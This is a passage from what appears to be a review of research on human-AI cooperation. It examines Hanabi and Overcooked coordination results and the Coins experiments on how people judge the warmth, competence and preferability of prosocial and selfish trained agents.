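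The problem is starker in Hanabi, a card game in which two to five players try to stack cards in order. Players see their partners' cards but not their own, and they can give only a limited number of hints. The best possible score is 25. Agents trained in self-play get close to it by inventing codes. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the newest card was playable, which a person would not guess. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) reports that learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when they played together.

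Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, designed a training method that discourages arbitrary codes. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected the published scores:

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With separately trained agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong self-play agent | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
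| Other-Play agent | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The two agents scored almost equally when paired with copies of themselves, but one scored far better with people. The self-play agent also did quite well with separately trained agents of its own type, so even a good score with those partners doesn't reliably predict how an agent will do with a person. The human scores come from a small group, and conditions differed between studies, so the exact sizes of the gaps are somewhat uncertain.

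Siu and colleagues then asked 29 people to play three games with the Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions. The participants didn't know which was which. Their scores with the two partners did not differ significantly, but they clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and found it easier to understand. One participant scored a total of 57 points with the Other-Play agent and 28 with SmartBot, but still strongly preferred SmartBot. Experienced players disliked the Other-Play agent most, perhaps because its moves broke the conventions they relied on.

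### Training with more varied partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) found a simple way to weaken these habits. They trained 32 Overcooked agents separately and saved a copy of each before training, halfway through and at the end. They then trained a new agent to play well with all the saved copies, which no longer learned and so could not adapt to it.

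In a study with 114 people, teams with the new agent served more soup than teams with agents trained through self-play, in a population of agents, or with a human model. People also preferred the new agent to each of the others, though its lead over the agent trained with the human model was narrow.

The weak partners mattered a great deal. When Strouse and colleagues left out the earlier versions of these partners and kept only the fully trained ones, the number of soups served with a simulated person fell from 10.6 to 4.7. People in the study often stood still, which an agent rarely sees in training if all its partners are experts.

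All of those training partners had the same goal, though. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) illustrates the problem with a person who prefers tomato soup in a kitchen that also has onions. An agent trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues ignores this preference and adds onions to the person's tomatoes, which spoils the order. The paper proposes training with partners who differ in what they want as well as in how well they play. A mixed-motive game requires something similar, because the most important difference between two people in Coins may be how much they care about the agent's score.

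Later work has superseded some of the early results. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play Hanabi with a wider range of agents. Learned agents trained to avoid private conventions received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, so people don't simply prefer hand-written rules. The team's score still predicted the ratings only weakly, with a correlation of 0.35, or 0.20 after excluding an agent that played at random. People reacted badly to moves that looked plainly wrong, such as discarding a card that hints had already shown to be playable.

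*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested agents with 25 people in Overcooked. In one kitchen, an agent trained on a deliberately varied set of conventions scored higher with them than an expert human partner did. Training with varied partners is now a standard starting point, and *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses the method of Strouse and colleagues as one of its baselines. But when 40 people played with newer kinds of agent in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), they still generally scored lower than two agents playing together.

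### Predictions for games with people

For Coins, the arithmetic gives a different pattern for each way a person might respond when a prosocial agent replaces a greedy one:

| What the person does | Change in person's points | Change in joint score | Share of own-colour coins in what the person picks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays greedy | +15 | +10 | Rises from 50% to 67% |
| Stays considerate | +15 | +10 | Stays at 100% |
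| Was greedy, becomes considerate | +10 | +20 | Rises from 50% to 100% |
| Was considerate, becomes greedy | +20 | 0 | Falls from 100% to 67% |

People should earn more with the prosocial agent in every case, so higher earnings are no evidence that they cooperated. Their earnings rise most when they start to exploit it. A higher share of own-colour coins isn't proof of cooperation either, because the agent leaves those coins alone and even a person who stays greedy gets more of them. To tell the cases apart, an experiment has to record how many coins of each colour people pick up, or at least both players' scores. The gain in earnings should be larger when the agents are skilful than when random moves slow them down.

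People can respond to an agent's restraint only if they notice it, and a one-minute game gives them few chances to do so. About nine coins of the person's own colour appear in that time, and the person may reach several before the agent has a chance to pass them up. If people play much the same way with both agents in their first game but treat the two differently by their third, they probably needed time to work out what the agent was doing.

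If people mainly care about points, they should cooperate more with a conditional agent than with an unconditional one in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The difference should grow as they learn how the agent reacts and disappear in a single simultaneous round. If people cooperate just as much with an agent that never retaliates, something other than points is keeping them from defecting, such as guilt or a habit of fairness.

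Prosocial agents will probably reach lower joint scores with people than with their own copies. An agent that has trained with partners of varying selfishness should lose less of its score than one that has trained only with copies of itself. The Hanabi results also suggest that when people score equally well with two agents, they'll prefer the one whose moves make sense to them.

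## How people judged trained agents in the Coins experiments

McKee and colleagues ran three studies, first presented at a conference in 2022, to test whether people notice an agent's restraint in Coins. In all, 501 people played with trained agents and rated how warm and how competent the agents seemed.

### Four agents and three studies

The researchers trained two agents on a selfish reward (an SVO of 0°) and two on a prosocial one (45°). One agent of each kind was "steady" and carried out every move it chose. The other was "trembling", and at each step there was a 50 per cent chance that a random action would replace the one it chose. If all five possible actions (moving in four directions or standing still) were equally likely, the random action would match the chosen one a fifth of the time, so about 40 per cent of a trembling agent's moves would differ from the ones it chose.

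McKee and colleagues predicted that an agent's reward would affect only how warm it seemed, and its errors only how competent it seemed. For example, a reliable prosocial agent should seem both warm and competent, and an error-prone selfish one neither.

The participants were US residents recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research. They were 33 years old on average, and all had completed at least 20 earlier studies on the site. They read the rules, practised by collecting five coins on their own, and then played one-minute games in a room of 11 by 11 cells. A strip at the top of the screen showed the last three coins that either player had picked up, but not a running total of anyone's score. Participants therefore had to judge the other player mainly by watching what they did.

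| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 101 | 99 | 301 |
| Agents each person met | All four | All four | One |
| Games before the last rating | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Payoffs | Canonical | 2 points added to each | 2 points added to each |
| Fixed pay | $2.50 | $2.50 | $1.25 |
| Average bonus | $7.43 | $6.77 | $1.25 |

In Studies 1 and 2, each participant played with both agents from each of the six possible pairs of the four agents, in random order, and so met each agent three times. Each agent kept the same colour throughout, so participants could recognise it. Participants rated their partner after every game and, after every second game, said which of the last two partners they preferred. In Study 3, the researchers assigned each participant one agent at random. The participant played one game with it, rated it, and only then learned that there would be a choice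 about the next game.

The four rating questions had the form "How warm was your co-player from that round?", with answers from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Extremely"). Some of the published averages are below 1, so McKee and colleagues apparently recoded the answers to run from 0 to 4. If so, 1 in the published averages means "slightly", 2 means "somewhat" and 3 means "moderately".

### The ratings

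| Average rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth of prosocial agents | 2.52 | 2.48 | 2.14 |
| Warmth of selfish agents | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Competence of steady agents | 2.53 | 2.49 | 2.75 |
| Competence of trembling agents | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

The agents' reward made a very large difference to how warm participants found them. In Study 1, participants rated the prosocial agents between "somewhat" and "moderately" warm on average, and the selfish ones a little below "slightly". The gap was 1.77 points, or about 1.3 standard deviations, calculated from the published spread of the ratings. Random errors lowered competence ratings by only 0.53 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations, even though they caused a wrong move almost every other step.

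Participants also tended to give the same agent similar ratings each time. McKee and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when a person always gives the same agent the same rating and close to 0 when the ratings are unrelated. In Study 1 it was 0.68 for "warm", 0.57 for "competent" and 0.56 for "intelligent". (For "well-intentioned" they report 0.77, outside its interval of 0.66 to 0.73, so at least one of those numbers must be a misprint.) In Study 2 it was about 0.7 for both warmth questions and just over 0.5 for both competence questions. People seem to form a firmer impression of a player's warmth than of its competence after a minute of Coins.

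The gap in warmth ratings between prosocial and selfish agents was 1.69 points in Study 2, almost the same as in Study 1, although much less money was at stake. If a selfish agent in Study 1 takes a coin of the person's colour that the person was about to reach, the person misses 1 point and loses 2 more, which costs 30 cents at ten cents a point. In Study 2, the person misses 3 points at two cents each, or 6 cents, and nobody's score ever goes down. People apparently judged an agent more by what it did than by how much money it cost them.

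Study 3 is the stricter test, because participants had only one minute to watch their agent and no other agent to compare it with. The gap in warmth between prosocial and selfish agents shrank to 1.35 points, which is still large. All of the decline came from the prosocial agents, whose warmth fell to 2.14, while the selfish agents scored 0.79, the same as in Study 2. So people recognised a selfish agent within a minute and without a comparison. Perhaps prosocial agents were rated less warm because taking coins is easier to notice than leaving them, since a player who never takes your coins may just not have reached them yet. But Studies 1 and 2 gave participants both a comparison and two more games with each agent, so these results don't separate the effects of the two.

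### Errors and warmth

Contrary to the prediction, the random errors affected how warm the agents seemed as well as how competent. On average, participants rated agents that made random errors slightly warmer than agents that did not, at 1.73 against 1.55 in Study 1 and 1.76 against 1.52 in Study 2.

These averages combine two opposite effects, because errors raised the warmth ratings of one kind of agent and lowered those of the other. The $F$-statistic compares the size of an effect with the noise in the data. In Study 1, $F$ was 9.2 for the overall effect of errors on warmth and 56.7 for the interaction, which is how much that effect depended on the agent's reward. Every participant met every agent equally often, and in a balanced design like this, the interaction can be stronger than the overall effect only if errors moved the two ratings in opposite directions. Working back from the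 published figures gives a rise of roughly 0.6 points and a fall of roughly 0.2 in Study 1, and about 0.8 and 0.4 in Study 2.

Presumably errors raised the warmth ratings of the selfish agents, because a selfish agent that makes errors takes fewer of the person's coins, while a prosocial agent that makes errors sometimes takes one by accident. In Study 3, errors made no overall difference to warmth, but the interaction between errors and reward remained, though weaker ($p = 0.022$). The reward an agent was trained on mattered far more than its errors. Even if errors had shifted the Study 1 ratings in whichever direction narrowed the gap most, the least warm prosocial agent would still have been rated more than a point above the warmest selfish one.

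In all three studies, random moves lowered the competence ratings of prosocial and selfish agents by about the same amount, with no interaction between errors and reward.

### Did the reward cause the difference?

The selfish and prosocial agents had the same kind of neural network, learning algorithm and amount of training, and differed only in the angle in the reward. Participants met the agents in random order in Studies 1 and 2, and met one randomly assigned agent in Study 3. This is good evidence that the reward setting caused the difference in perceived warmth. Participants saw only how the agents moved, so the setting affected their judgements through the agents' behaviour.

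Each combination of settings had only one agent, so any quirk an agent picked up in training is mixed in with the effect of its reward. This hardly matters for warmth, because the gap is big and leaving other people's coins alone is what the prosocial reward should produce. It matters more for small differences in competence, which might come from one agent's quirk.

People might also have called an agent warm simply because they earned more with it. An experiment by the same researchers helps here. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, reported nine studies with 3,300 participants in all. In the last of these, 1,040 people played two rounds of a graded Prisoner's Dilemma with trained agents. Each player started a round with 10 tokens and chose how many to give away, and the other player received five tokens for each one given.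 If player $i$ gives $c_i$ tokens and the other gives $c_{-i}$, player $i$ ends the round with

$$r_i = 10 - c_i + 5c_{-i}.$$

Two players who give everything get 50 tokens each, and two who give nothing keep 10 each. A player who gives nothing while their partner gives everything gets 60. Each token was worth one cent to the participant.

The agents had SVO angles of 0°, 45° or 90°, in the earlier version of SVO that penalises an agent for missing a target split. Before playing, participants read a description of how far the agent's reward matched their own. They then made their first choice and rated the agent before seeing its choice. Average warmth, this time on the printed scale of 1 to 5, was already 2.26 for the agents whose rewards were least aligned with theirs, 2.80 for the middle group and 3.08 for the most aligned. Participants hadn't received any points yet, so these ratings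 can't reflect gratitude for them.

After two rounds, the agent's reward accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in warmth ratings, compared with 9 per cent at the start. Seeing the agent's choices therefore affected the ratings well beyond reading about its goals, though by then participants also knew what they had earned. Participants who rated the agent as warmer at the start gave it more tokens in the first round, but their initial ratings of its competence made no significant difference to how many they gave.

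Description alone can have a much weaker effect. In an earlier study from the 2023 paper, McKee and colleagues asked 901 people to read about a fictional system called Rho. Some read, for example, that its designers had rewarded Rho for helping a partner win games, and others that they had rewarded it for beating its opponents. The helpful descriptions raised people's ratings of how well Rho's interests matched their own only from 3.15 to 3.31 on a five-point scale. Labeling an AI product as prosocial may have little effect on how people judge it if they can't watch it behave.

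The second game and the third angle make the Coins result less isolated, but they leave several gaps. McKee and colleagues tried only 0° and 45° in Coins. Given the game's payoffs, an agent at 30° should also leave the person's coins alone, and people might find it just as warm. Perceived warmth might then jump at some angle instead of rising steadily with the agent's concern for others. No agent was designed to retaliate, so it is unclear whether people would see one that protects itself as fair or cold. The agents could not speak, explain themselves or apologise for a wrong move. The participants all lived in one country and spent only a minute at a time with an agent, so the experiments can't show how people would feel about a partner after working with it for a month.

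### Why the kinder agents seemed less able

Participants also rated the prosocial agents as less competent than the selfish ones, which the researchers had not predicted. The prosocial agents averaged 2.10 and the selfish ones 2.42 in Study 1, and 2.09 and 2.35 in Study 2. In Study 3, the effect was just short of significant ($p = 0.05$).

A simple explanation is that the participants were right, in a sense. The prosocial agents collected fewer coins in training, and someone who sees an agent walk past a coin may think it missed it. Participants had to decide for themselves what the questionnaire meant by competence. If competence in Coins means picking up coins, the selfish agents were more competent. But it could also mean achieving what the agent was trained to achieve, in which case a prosocial agent shows competence when it passes over a mismatching coin.

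Another possibility is that people see selfishness itself as a sign of ability. In *Can't Do or Won't Do?* (Kulms, Mattar and Kopp, 2016), 77 people played a puzzle game like Tetris in which they advised an agent on which of two blocks to take. One block was worth twice as many points to whoever placed it. Some agents followed the advice, while others ignored it and took the valuable block. Participants rated the agents that ignored advice as less trustworthy but more competent. An agent that placed its blocks at random and always took the valuable one seemed nearly as competent as the skilled agents, though it played much worse. Kulms and colleagues suggest that people took the behaviour to be deliberate, which may be why the agent seemed competent.

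The effect did not reappear when two of these researchers, Kulms and Kopp, ran a larger version of the experiment in *A Social Cognition Perspective on Human–Computer Trust* (2018). They varied selfishness and skill separately, with 80 German students who each played with one kind of agent. In every round, the student suggested a block worth 5 points or one worth 10, and the agent placed one and left the other to the student. The unselfish agent accepted any suggestion, while the selfish agent always took the 10-point block. A simple rule scored every position for the block, and the skilled agent used the best position while the unskilled agent used the worst. Both players earned the same bonus for completing enough rows, which was impossible with the unskilled agent.

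The students played a one-off game in which they could give tokens to the agent, as a measure of trust. They then rated the agent on 25 pairs of adjectives, such as cold–warm and unintelligent–intelligent. Kulms and Kopp condensed these ratings into standardised scores with an average of zero.

| Agent | Warmth | Competence | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselfish and skilled | 1.14 | 0.60 | 4.00 |
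| Unselfish and unskilled | −0.33 | −0.61 | 2.45 |
| Selfish and skilled | −0.20 | 0.32 | 2.50 |
| Selfish and unskilled | −0.62 | −0.30 | 2.10 |

Here only skill had a significant effect on how competent people judged the agents to be, and selfish agents did not seem more competent overall. The difference from the 2016 study may be due to the unskilled agents. People might think a player that places blocks at random has a plan, but they would not think so of a player that always picks the worst place. If that is right, people use selfishness as a clue to competence mainly when they can't judge skill directly. They would have reason to do so in Coins, because the games are short, errors are random and there is no running score.

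The warmth scores differ from the Coins results. Selfishness lowered warmth and trust only when the agent was skilled. The students saw an unskilled agent as cold and trusted it little, whether it was selfish or not. In Coins, random errors seem to have made selfish agents seem warmer, and prosocial agents still seemed warm despite their errors.

The payoffs can explain this. In the puzzle game, the student needs a skilled partner to earn the bonus, so poor play by the agent makes the student lose points and could even look like sabotage. In Coins, a person can collect their own coins without help, and a clumsy selfish partner does less harm than a skilled one. People probably see a skilled partner as warmer when its skill benefits them and as less warm when it uses that skill against them.

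Competence also doesn't seem to put people off when they have no reason to connect it with selfishness. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) told 400 US residents whether their partner was a person or an AI agent, whether it wanted what was best for the participant or for itself, and whether its skill at the game was 1 or 10 out of 10. Participants then decided how many of 10 tokens to send their partner, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. They sent an average of 5.56 tokens to highly skilled partners and 4.89 to unskilled ones.

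Warmth mattered more than competence, especially for AI. People sent about 6.3 tokens to a well-meaning partner, whether human or AI, but 4.85 to a self-interested person and only 3.47 to a self-interested AI agent. Samson and Zaleskiewicz suggest that participants in the Coins studies may have linked selfishness with competence. Their own experiment can't confirm this, because it told participants in writing about each partner's intentions and competence, so they didn't have to infer one from the other.

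The 2023 experiment with the graded Prisoner's Dilemma gives another reason to be careful with competence ratings. Half of the participants had to press a button before the agent would make its choice, while for the others it started by itself. Participants rated the self-starting agents 3.68 for competence and the button-started agents 3.36, although needing a button press has no bearing on how well an agent chooses. McKee and colleagues conclude that people take independence as a sign of competence. A selfish Coins agent that heads straight for every coin may seem more competent for the same reason.

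### What people wrote about the agents

At the end of each Coins study, participants described their partners in their own words. They remembered 82 per cent of the agents well enough to describe them in Study 1, 77 per cent in Study 2 and 94 per cent in Study 3. McKee and colleagues scored the descriptions with VADER, a program that uses a dictionary of emotional words to rate how positive or negative a text is. In all three studies, the warmer a participant had judged an agent during the games, the more positively they described it afterwards. Perceived competence had no detectable effect on tone in Study 1, and its effect was about a third as large as that of warmth in Studies 2 and 3.

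The selfish agents made some people angry. One participant wrote, "Almost felt like he was taunting me." Another reported "anger and hatred towards this green character" and wanted to delete it from the game, adding that "we both could have benefited by collecting our own colors." This person understood the dilemma and blamed the agent, as one might blame a human player. But the agent had learned to collect coins regardless of the effect on the other player's score, and nothing in its training had given it a reason to taunt anyone.

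The comments on prosocial agents were gentler, but some were condescending. One participant found an agent "almost too cautious" and "easy to pick on". Another said an agent "wasn't very smart" and "moved so erratically", and this agent sounds like the trembling version. These remarks fit the lower competence ratings and suggest that some people mistook restraint for timidity or a lack of intelligence.

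Several participants also felt guilty about how they had treated the prosocial agents. McKee and colleagues point out that this conflicts with other researchers' claim that people are keen to exploit benevolent AI. They present the comments as anecdotes and don't count how many people expressed guilt, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks. One participant who thought the red player was "too nice" felt bad and tried to take fewer of its points, but the one who had called an agent not very smart wrote, "I stole some of their coins because it was easy," and felt bad only afterwards.

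## Which agents people preferred, and what their scores add

People who played Coins preferred the agents they found warm. In the first two studies, they also slightly preferred agents that seemed less competent. McKee and colleagues used participants' scores to help predict these preferences but did not report how much people earned with each agent.

### Choosing between two partners

In Studies 1 and 2, participants compared the agents in pairs on a five-point scale, which the researchers recoded to run from 0 (full preference for one partner) to 1 (full preference for the other).

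They report most effects as odds ratios. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of an outcome are multiplied when a predictor rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect and anything below 1 means the odds fall.

In Study 1, the odds of preferring one partner over the other were multiplied by 2.23 for each point warmer it seemed. A one-point difference would move an otherwise indifferent participant from 0.5 to about 0.69 on the recoded scale. Prosocial agents seemed 1.77 points warmer than selfish ones on average, which would move that participant to about 0.81. In Study 2, the odds ratio for warmth was 2.63.

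Perceived competence had a smaller effect in the opposite direction, with odds ratios of 0.78 in Study 1 and about 0.81 in Study 2. If one partner seemed a point more competent than the other and equally warm, an otherwise indifferent participant's probability of choosing the more competent partner would fall from 0.5 to about 0.44.

People also preferred partners with whom they had scored more points. Each extra point multiplied the odds of preferring a partner by 1.12 in Study 1, where a point was worth ten cents, and by 1.06 in Study 2, where it was worth two cents.

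McKee and colleagues tested whether ratings or scores predicted preferences better by fitting separate models and comparing their AIC (Akaike information criterion). AIC measures how badly a model fits the data and adds a penalty for each quantity the model estimates, so a lower value is better. The values can be compared only within a study.

| AIC of a model that predicts preference from | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
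|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents the person met | 1661.9 | 1608.7 | 372.5 |
| The person's score | 1697.2 | 2049.4 | 390.5 |
| Warmth and competence ratings | 1611.2 | 1510.4 | 356.2 |

The ratings gave the best predictions in all three studies. They were more predictive than knowing which agents a person had met, probably because no two games go the same way and people form different impressions of the same agent.

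A further model for each study included both ratings and the score, measured in standard deviations so that their effects could be compared:

| Odds ratio for one standard deviation | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 3.02 | 5.56 | 2.27 |
| The person's score | 2.13 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Competence | 0.85 | 0.80 | Not significant |

So score still mattered among people who gave the same ratings. In Study 1, its effect was not far behind that of warmth.

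### Playing again or playing alone

In Study 3, participants chose whether to play another game with the same agent or play alone, with money at stake. The study tested whether the ratings also predicted this choice. McKee and colleagues gave each participant only one agent because playing with several can tire people, and the order in which they meet the agents can affect their choices.

Warmth predicted this choice too. Each extra point of warmth multiplied the odds of playing with the agent again by 2.10, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 68 per cent. Competence made no detectable difference ($p = 0.88$). In a model without the ratings, each point a participant had scored multiplied the odds by 1.06.

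The published statistics give the choice rate for only one of the four agents, the regression baseline, which the researchers don't name. Its odds were 1.88, so about 65 per cent of the people who met it chose it again (confidence interval 54 to 75 per cent). The rates differed significantly between agents ($p < 0.001$).

The fit statistics imply that either 58 or 42 per cent of participants chose to play with their agent again. The model based on agent identity has an AIC of 372.5, of which 8 is the penalty for its four estimated quantities. Subtracting the penalty and adding the test statistic for identity, 45.4, gives a misfit of 409.9 for a model without agent identity. With 301 participants, that misfit requires a split of about 174 to 127, but it is the same whichever option was more popular. If the rate was 42 per cent, most people turned down the agent they had met, even though half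 the agents were prosocial.

A person who cares only about money might make the same choices as someone who cares about warmth. Playing alone, participants had the room to themselves and earned 3 points for each coin they reached. Suppose $q$ is the chance that a person playing alone would have reached a coin that the agent would otherwise collect. The person can then expect $3q$ points from that coin alone. With a prosocial agent, which collects its own colour, the person gets 2 points for it. Playing with the agent therefore pays better when

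$$2 > 3q, \quad\text{or}\quad q < \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

A selfish agent takes about as many coins of the person's colour as of its own. The person gets nothing when it takes a coin of their colour and 2 points when it takes one of its own, an average of 1 point per coin, so playing with this agent is worthwhile only if $q < 1/3$. If $q$ is between a third and two-thirds, a purely self-interested person should play again with a prosocial agent and avoid a selfish one.

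McKee and colleagues take the close match between stated and revealed preferences as a sign that people's stated preferences reflect what they would actually choose. The match is encouraging but indirect evidence, because the studies had different participants and different choices. The alternative to an agent was another agent in Studies 1 and 2, and no partner at all in Study 3. Nobody both stated a preference and made a choice with money at stake, so the studies can't show how often the two agree in the same person.

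### Why competence counted against an agent

The researchers had predicted that people would prefer agents that seemed both warm and competent. In the paper's conference version, they write that their sample "favored incompetent agents over competent agents". That claim is broader than the regressions support, because the odds ratios for competence compare agents that seemed equally warm.

The result is also unusual. Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues found in *Social perception in Human-AI teams* that people were more receptive to an AI teammate that seemed competent as well as warm. Their participants considered a teammate, whose skill would help the team, whereas the partner in Coins may effectively be an opponent.

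The most natural explanation is that an able selfish agent does more harm than a clumsy one. Participants in Study 2 did prefer the trembling selfish agent to the steady one. If people simply disliked competence, they should also have preferred the trembling prosocial agent to the steady one, but McKee and colleagues mention no such preference. The explanation also fits research on how people judge each other. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), a paper on teams of people and robots, reviews that research and concludes that others may treat competent but cold individuals with caution or exclude them.

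Losing points to able agents probably doesn't fully explain why people disliked them, though. Competence still had a significant negative effect in both studies when the model included the person's score. That effect should have disappeared if the lost points were the only reason. But the score is an imperfect measure of harm, since it also depends on luck and on how well the person played.

Another explanation is that the experiment made people think competitively. Participants earned money only for their own points, and someone who sees the other player as a rival would rather face a weak one. Study 3 is some evidence against this, because the effect of competence disappeared even though most of the instructions were the same and the payoffs were those of Study 2. But the repeated question about which of two partners was better may have encouraged rivalry, and Study 3 didn't ask it. Study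 3 was also less likely to detect a small effect, because each person made one choice instead of six comparisons.

The effect might also come from the particular agents in the study. The researchers tested only two levels of error, and an agent that jerks about at random differs from a steady one in more than skill. It may look harmless or funny, and people may warm to it in ways the two warmth questions don't measure. Nobody has tested whether people would also prefer a slightly slower agent to a fast one, so the result may not extend to ordinary differences in ability.

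There is also a statistical explanation. Participants saw the selfish agents as more competent than the prosocial ones. If a warmth rating after a one-minute game is only a rough measure of how selfishly an agent behaved, the competence rating will reflect some of the selfishness that the warmth rating missed. Competence would then seem to put people off even if nobody minded it. Both this effect and the harm done by able selfish agents could contribute to the result, and together they seem to explain it better than a general dislike of competence. Such a dislike is also hard to reconcile with Studies 2 and 3, where people described agents slightly more positively if the agents seemed competent.

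A more direct test would estimate the effect of competence separately for selfish and prosocial agents. If harm is the reason, competence should count against a selfish agent but not against a prosocial one. In Study 3, the two effects could have cancelled out.

### Why a weak predictor can still matter

An agent that takes a person's coins lowers that person's score and also seems cold. Warmth may predict preferences so well partly because it reflects these losses. The AIC comparison therefore doesn't show that people care only about how a partner treats them and not about what they earn.

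A person's score in one game is a noisy measure of what the agent contributed, because it also depends on how many coins appeared, where they appeared and how quickly the person moved. Someone who scores badly with a prosocial agent in a game with few coins should still prefer that agent if they want to earn as much as possible next time, because the agent is likely to behave the same way again and the shortage of coins is unlikely to recur. A self-interested person can therefore be right to choose an agent more by its warmth than by their last score.

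Participants also had no running total of their scores and could only estimate how well they were doing. The regression compared the exact score, which they had never seen, with ratings they had just given. People who disliked an agent for any reason could express that in both the ratings and the preference. Rating a partner's warmth shortly before choosing may also have made warmth seem more important.

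Score explained 36 per cent of the variation in preferences in Study 1, about the same as agent identity. In Study 2, score explained only 21 per cent, while agent identity explained 40 per cent. The change in payoffs probably explains why score predicted preferences less well. In Study 2, the person gets 2 extra points for every coin that either player collects, and the number of coins that appear in a game varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4. Four more coins could therefore add 8 points to the person's score from these extra points alone, whatever the agent was like.

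The comparison also omits the number of the person's coins that the agent took, which is the most obvious alternative to the ratings. This number is as objective as the score and much closer to what people reacted to in their comments. The comparison shows that people's impressions predicted their preferences better than their total points did, but not that impressions predicted them better than the agent's actions did.

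People's impressions of an agent also depend on how it looks. *Virtual Agent Appearance, Social Perception, and Partner Preference in Immersive Environments* (Nosratabadi, 2026) describes four studies in which people played Coins in virtual reality with agents that looked like humans or robots. In two of these studies, people saw the robot-like agents as warmer, so a later study replaced the friendly-looking robot with a harsher-looking one. A designer could therefore make an agent seem warmer without making it any better for the person, and ratings alone would not show whether this had happened.

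An experiment could separate the effects of score and behaviour on people's preferences by randomly varying how many coins appear while the agent plays the same way. If people then preferred the partner from the game with more coins, their own score would be affecting their preference directly; otherwise, they would be judging the partner by its behaviour.

### Coins that nobody collects

McKee and colleagues added 2 points to each payoff because people react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. The change also altered what is best for the pair. If the players pick up $m$ matching and $x$ mismatching coins between them, the joint score in Studies 2 and 3 is

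$$5m + 3x = (m - x) + 4(m + x).$$

The first part is the joint score under the canonical rules. The second adds 4 points for every coin collected, of any colour. The number of coins the players collect now matters much more than which ones they collect, and the pair misses out on 3 or 5 points for each coin that nobody collects.

Two players who ignore colour and collect $N$ coins, half of each kind, earn $4N$ points together. Two players who collect only their own colour earn 5 points for each coin, so this restraint lowers their joint score if it reduces the number of coins they collect by more than a fifth.

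Prosocial agents collected fewer coins than selfish ones in training, so they could well do the same when playing with a person. The next table gives an invented but plausible example. With the selfish agent, each player picks up three coins of each colour. The prosocial agent picks up only three coins, all its own colour. The person then picks up five coins of their own colour and two of the agent's, and leaves the rest.

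| | With the selfish agent | With the prosocial agent |
|---|---|---|
| Matching coins collected | 6 | 8 |
| Mismatching coins collected | 6 | 2 |
| Person's points, canonical rules | 0 | 7 |
| Joint score, canonical rules | 0 | 6 |
| Person's points, Studies 2 and 3 | 24 | 27 |
| Joint score, Studies 2 and 3 | 48 | 46 |

Under the canonical rules, both the person and the pair score higher with the prosocial agent. With the shifted payoffs, the same play still gives the person 3 more points but lowers the joint score by 2. The shift was meant to leave the dilemma intact, but it reverses which agent ranks higher by joint score.

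The average bonuses suggest players left many coins behind. Participants earned $7.43 over 12 games in Study 1, or about 6.2 points a game, and $6.77 in Study 2, or about 28.2 points a game. The shift gives the person 2 points for each coin collected by either player, so if people and agents played much the same way in both studies, the 22-point difference means each pair collected about 11 of the roughly 18 coins that appeared in a game. Some of the others must have appeared too late to reach, but an agent could clearly still have raised or lowered the total.

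The prosocial agents also seem to have learned under different rules from those in Studies 2 and 3. In training, the selfish agents' joint score stayed around zero, which would be impossible if every coin added at least 3 points. Under the canonical rules, an agent maximising the joint score should never take a mismatching coin. Under the shifted rules, taking one adds 3 points, while leaving it adds 5 if the person collects it and nothing otherwise. The agent should therefore take the coin if the person has less than a 60 per cent chance of collecting it. An agent that always left the person's coins alone would be more restrained than its prosocial reward required in this game.

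That restraint may still be good for the agent's reputation. Someone who sees an agent take a coin of their colour probably won't realise that they were unlikely to reach it themselves. An agent trained to maximise the joint score under the shifted rules might earn more for the pair but seem less warm. These studies weren't designed to detect such a conflict between preference and outcome.

### The comparison the studies leave out

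McKee and colleagues recorded each participant's score and used it in the regressions, but neither the article nor its appendix gives the average score with each agent, whether for the person, the agent or the pair. They also don't report how many coins of each colour people picked up with each agent, so we can't tell whether people returned the prosocial agents' restraint or took advantage of it.

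In Study 1, score predicted preferences about as well as agent identity did, and people preferred the agents they found warm. They very likely also earned more points themselves with the prosocial agents, judging by the payoffs in the canonical game. This advantage is less certain in Studies 2 and 3, because a prosocial agent may leave coins uncollected.

The joint score is harder to infer, because people may have earned more by taking the agent's coins, and the comments about guilt show that at least some did. The choices in Study 3 don't help us infer it, because participants had no stake in the agent's points.

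Simply comparing the second games of people who chose to play with their agent again and people who chose to play alone wouldn't show whether the first group earned more than they would have alone. People who had met a prosocial agent were probably more likely to choose another game with it, and those who went alone may have differed in skill. To find out, the researchers would have had to assign some participants to a second game regardless of their choice.

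The virtual-reality studies could help fill part of this gap. Nosratabadi has released the records of all four, which had 52, 52, 53 and 62 participants. Three of the studies compared prosocial with selfish agents. For each game, the files list the person's and the agent's scores and how many coins of each colour each collected, along with the ratings and stated preferences. Researchers could use them to check whether the agents people preferred also brought higher joint scores, and whether people took fewer of the agent's coins when the agent had left theirs alone.

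## Experiments that measured what people earned with trained agents

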